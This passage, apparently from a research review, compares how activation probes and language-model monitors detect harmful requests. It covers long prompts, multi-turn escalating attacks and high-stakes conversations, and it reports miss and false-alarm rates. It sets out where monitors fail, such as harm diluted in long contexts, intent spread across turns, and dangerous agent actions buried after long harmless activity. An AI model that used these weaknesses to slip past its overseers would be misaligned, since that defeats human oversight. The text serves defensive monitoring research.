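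Comparing placements of the request could also help show whether pooling causes a probe's misses. Because of the causal mask, a request at the start of a prompt has the same activations whatever code follows it. If a probe detects that request in a short prompt but misses it once the code is added, pooling must be the cause. If the request comes after the code, its activations may also have changed. The published tables combine results for the three placements, so they can't be used for this comparison.

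The third cause has little effect on these tests, because the whole harmful request is in one place and the monitor only has to find it, as in a needle-in-a-haystack test. A low miss rate therefore does not show that the probe would recognise harm that depends on two distant passages. Testing that would require prompts in which each passage appears equally often in harmful and harmless examples, so that only the combination distinguishes them.

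Long inputs can also cause errors in monitors that don't use a pooled probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that read the prompts directly, missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the long attacks than on the short ones. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that three other frontier models, used as monitors of coding agents, missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Better pooling may therefore not remove every weakness on long texts.

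### When a simple average is enough

On shorter texts, averaging often works well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and tool use. Attention pooling, the mean and an average weighted by the probe's own scores did best, with small differences between them. The maximum and the rolling maximum came close on one dataset of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words in them reveal the stakes.

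McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Averaging works best when the evidence is spread over many tokens, and longer text does not dilute that evidence if its share of the tokens stays the same. The last-token probe consistently did poorly, although the last token can attend to the whole conversation. Apparently the model had not gathered the answer there in a form that carried over to the new datasets.

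At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter.

Attention pooling also did well in Kramár and colleagues' own tests on Gemma-2-9B, which used ordinary classification tasks with training and test data from the same source. Its median AUROC was 0.983, while probes that used rolling windows or the maximum scored between 0.970 and 0.979, so the designs that mattered so much at 900,000 tokens made almost no difference here. The linear probe scored only 0.815, although logistic regression, another linear method, had reached 0.951 in earlier work. The researchers attribute the low score to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Such settings may also have hurt the mean probe's results on Gemini, but they would not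 explain why its miss rate rose from 13.69% to 99.13%.

Which method works best may also depend on the amount of training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention pooling needed a minimum amount of data to perform best, and that the mean was strongest on small datasets. An attention probe must learn both which tokens matter and how to classify them, so a small dataset may leave it with unreliable weights. The mean can do well with little data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of a model's answer and trained linear probes on only 600 prompts per dataset. The probes recognised unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.965 on one dataset and 0.886 on another.

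Results for the last token and the maximum vary with the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token was best for recognising environmental topics and the maximum was best for social and governance topics. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUROC. The researchers fitted each probe at the last token and then applied it to every token. As they point out, this shows that a probe fitted at one position may not work at others, and one fitted to all tokens might have done better.

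A probe can remain nearly as accurate when the input length changes. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained one probe on series of 10 to 20 numbers and another on series of 3 to 40. On lengths outside the narrower range, the first probe's estimates of uncertainty were only slightly less accurate. But those lengths differ by a much smaller factor than in the Gemini tests, where the long prompts were at least 90 times as long as the short attacks.

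### Harm spread over several turns

A conversation can look harmful as a whole even when each message looks harmless. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined such conversations in three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones and read it at the last token of the user's latest message. The separation was weak in early turns and strengthened as the conversation went on.

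Part of this increase may come from later messages that state the harmful aim more openly. To check how much depends on the history, Husieva and Alvarez also gave the models only the latest message. The separation generally became weaker, so the models had carried information from earlier turns to the final token. This does not show that they combined information from several messages, because the final token could carry a general sign of harm from a single earlier one. Putting the whole conversation into one message also weakened the separation, so the division into turns seems to matter as well as the content.

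Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on conversations that begin harmlessly and become openly malicious, and on similar conversations that stay harmless. The training data contained only 41 such attacks.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
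| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The selected probe missed far more of these conversations than of the long prompts, so the design that works for one concentrated request does not solve this problem. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses only slightly, from 35.91% to 29.34%. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, which suggests that it reacted to the topic of cybersecurity rather than to malicious intent. Because the attacks end with explicit requests, a monitor could detect them from the last turns alone, so a failure to integrate information can't explain the remaining misses.

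*The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closer to isolating the comparison of separate pieces of evidence, although its monitors are language models rather than probes. Each transcript of an agent at work contains one relevant value, and the other turns are independent of the correct answer. One transcript does not contain enough information to determine the answer, and monitors that saw only one stayed near 50% accuracy at every length. When they received a pair of transcripts and a rule for judging them, the effect of length depended on the model. From 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. Average accuracy across the seven declined smoothly, although no individual model's did.
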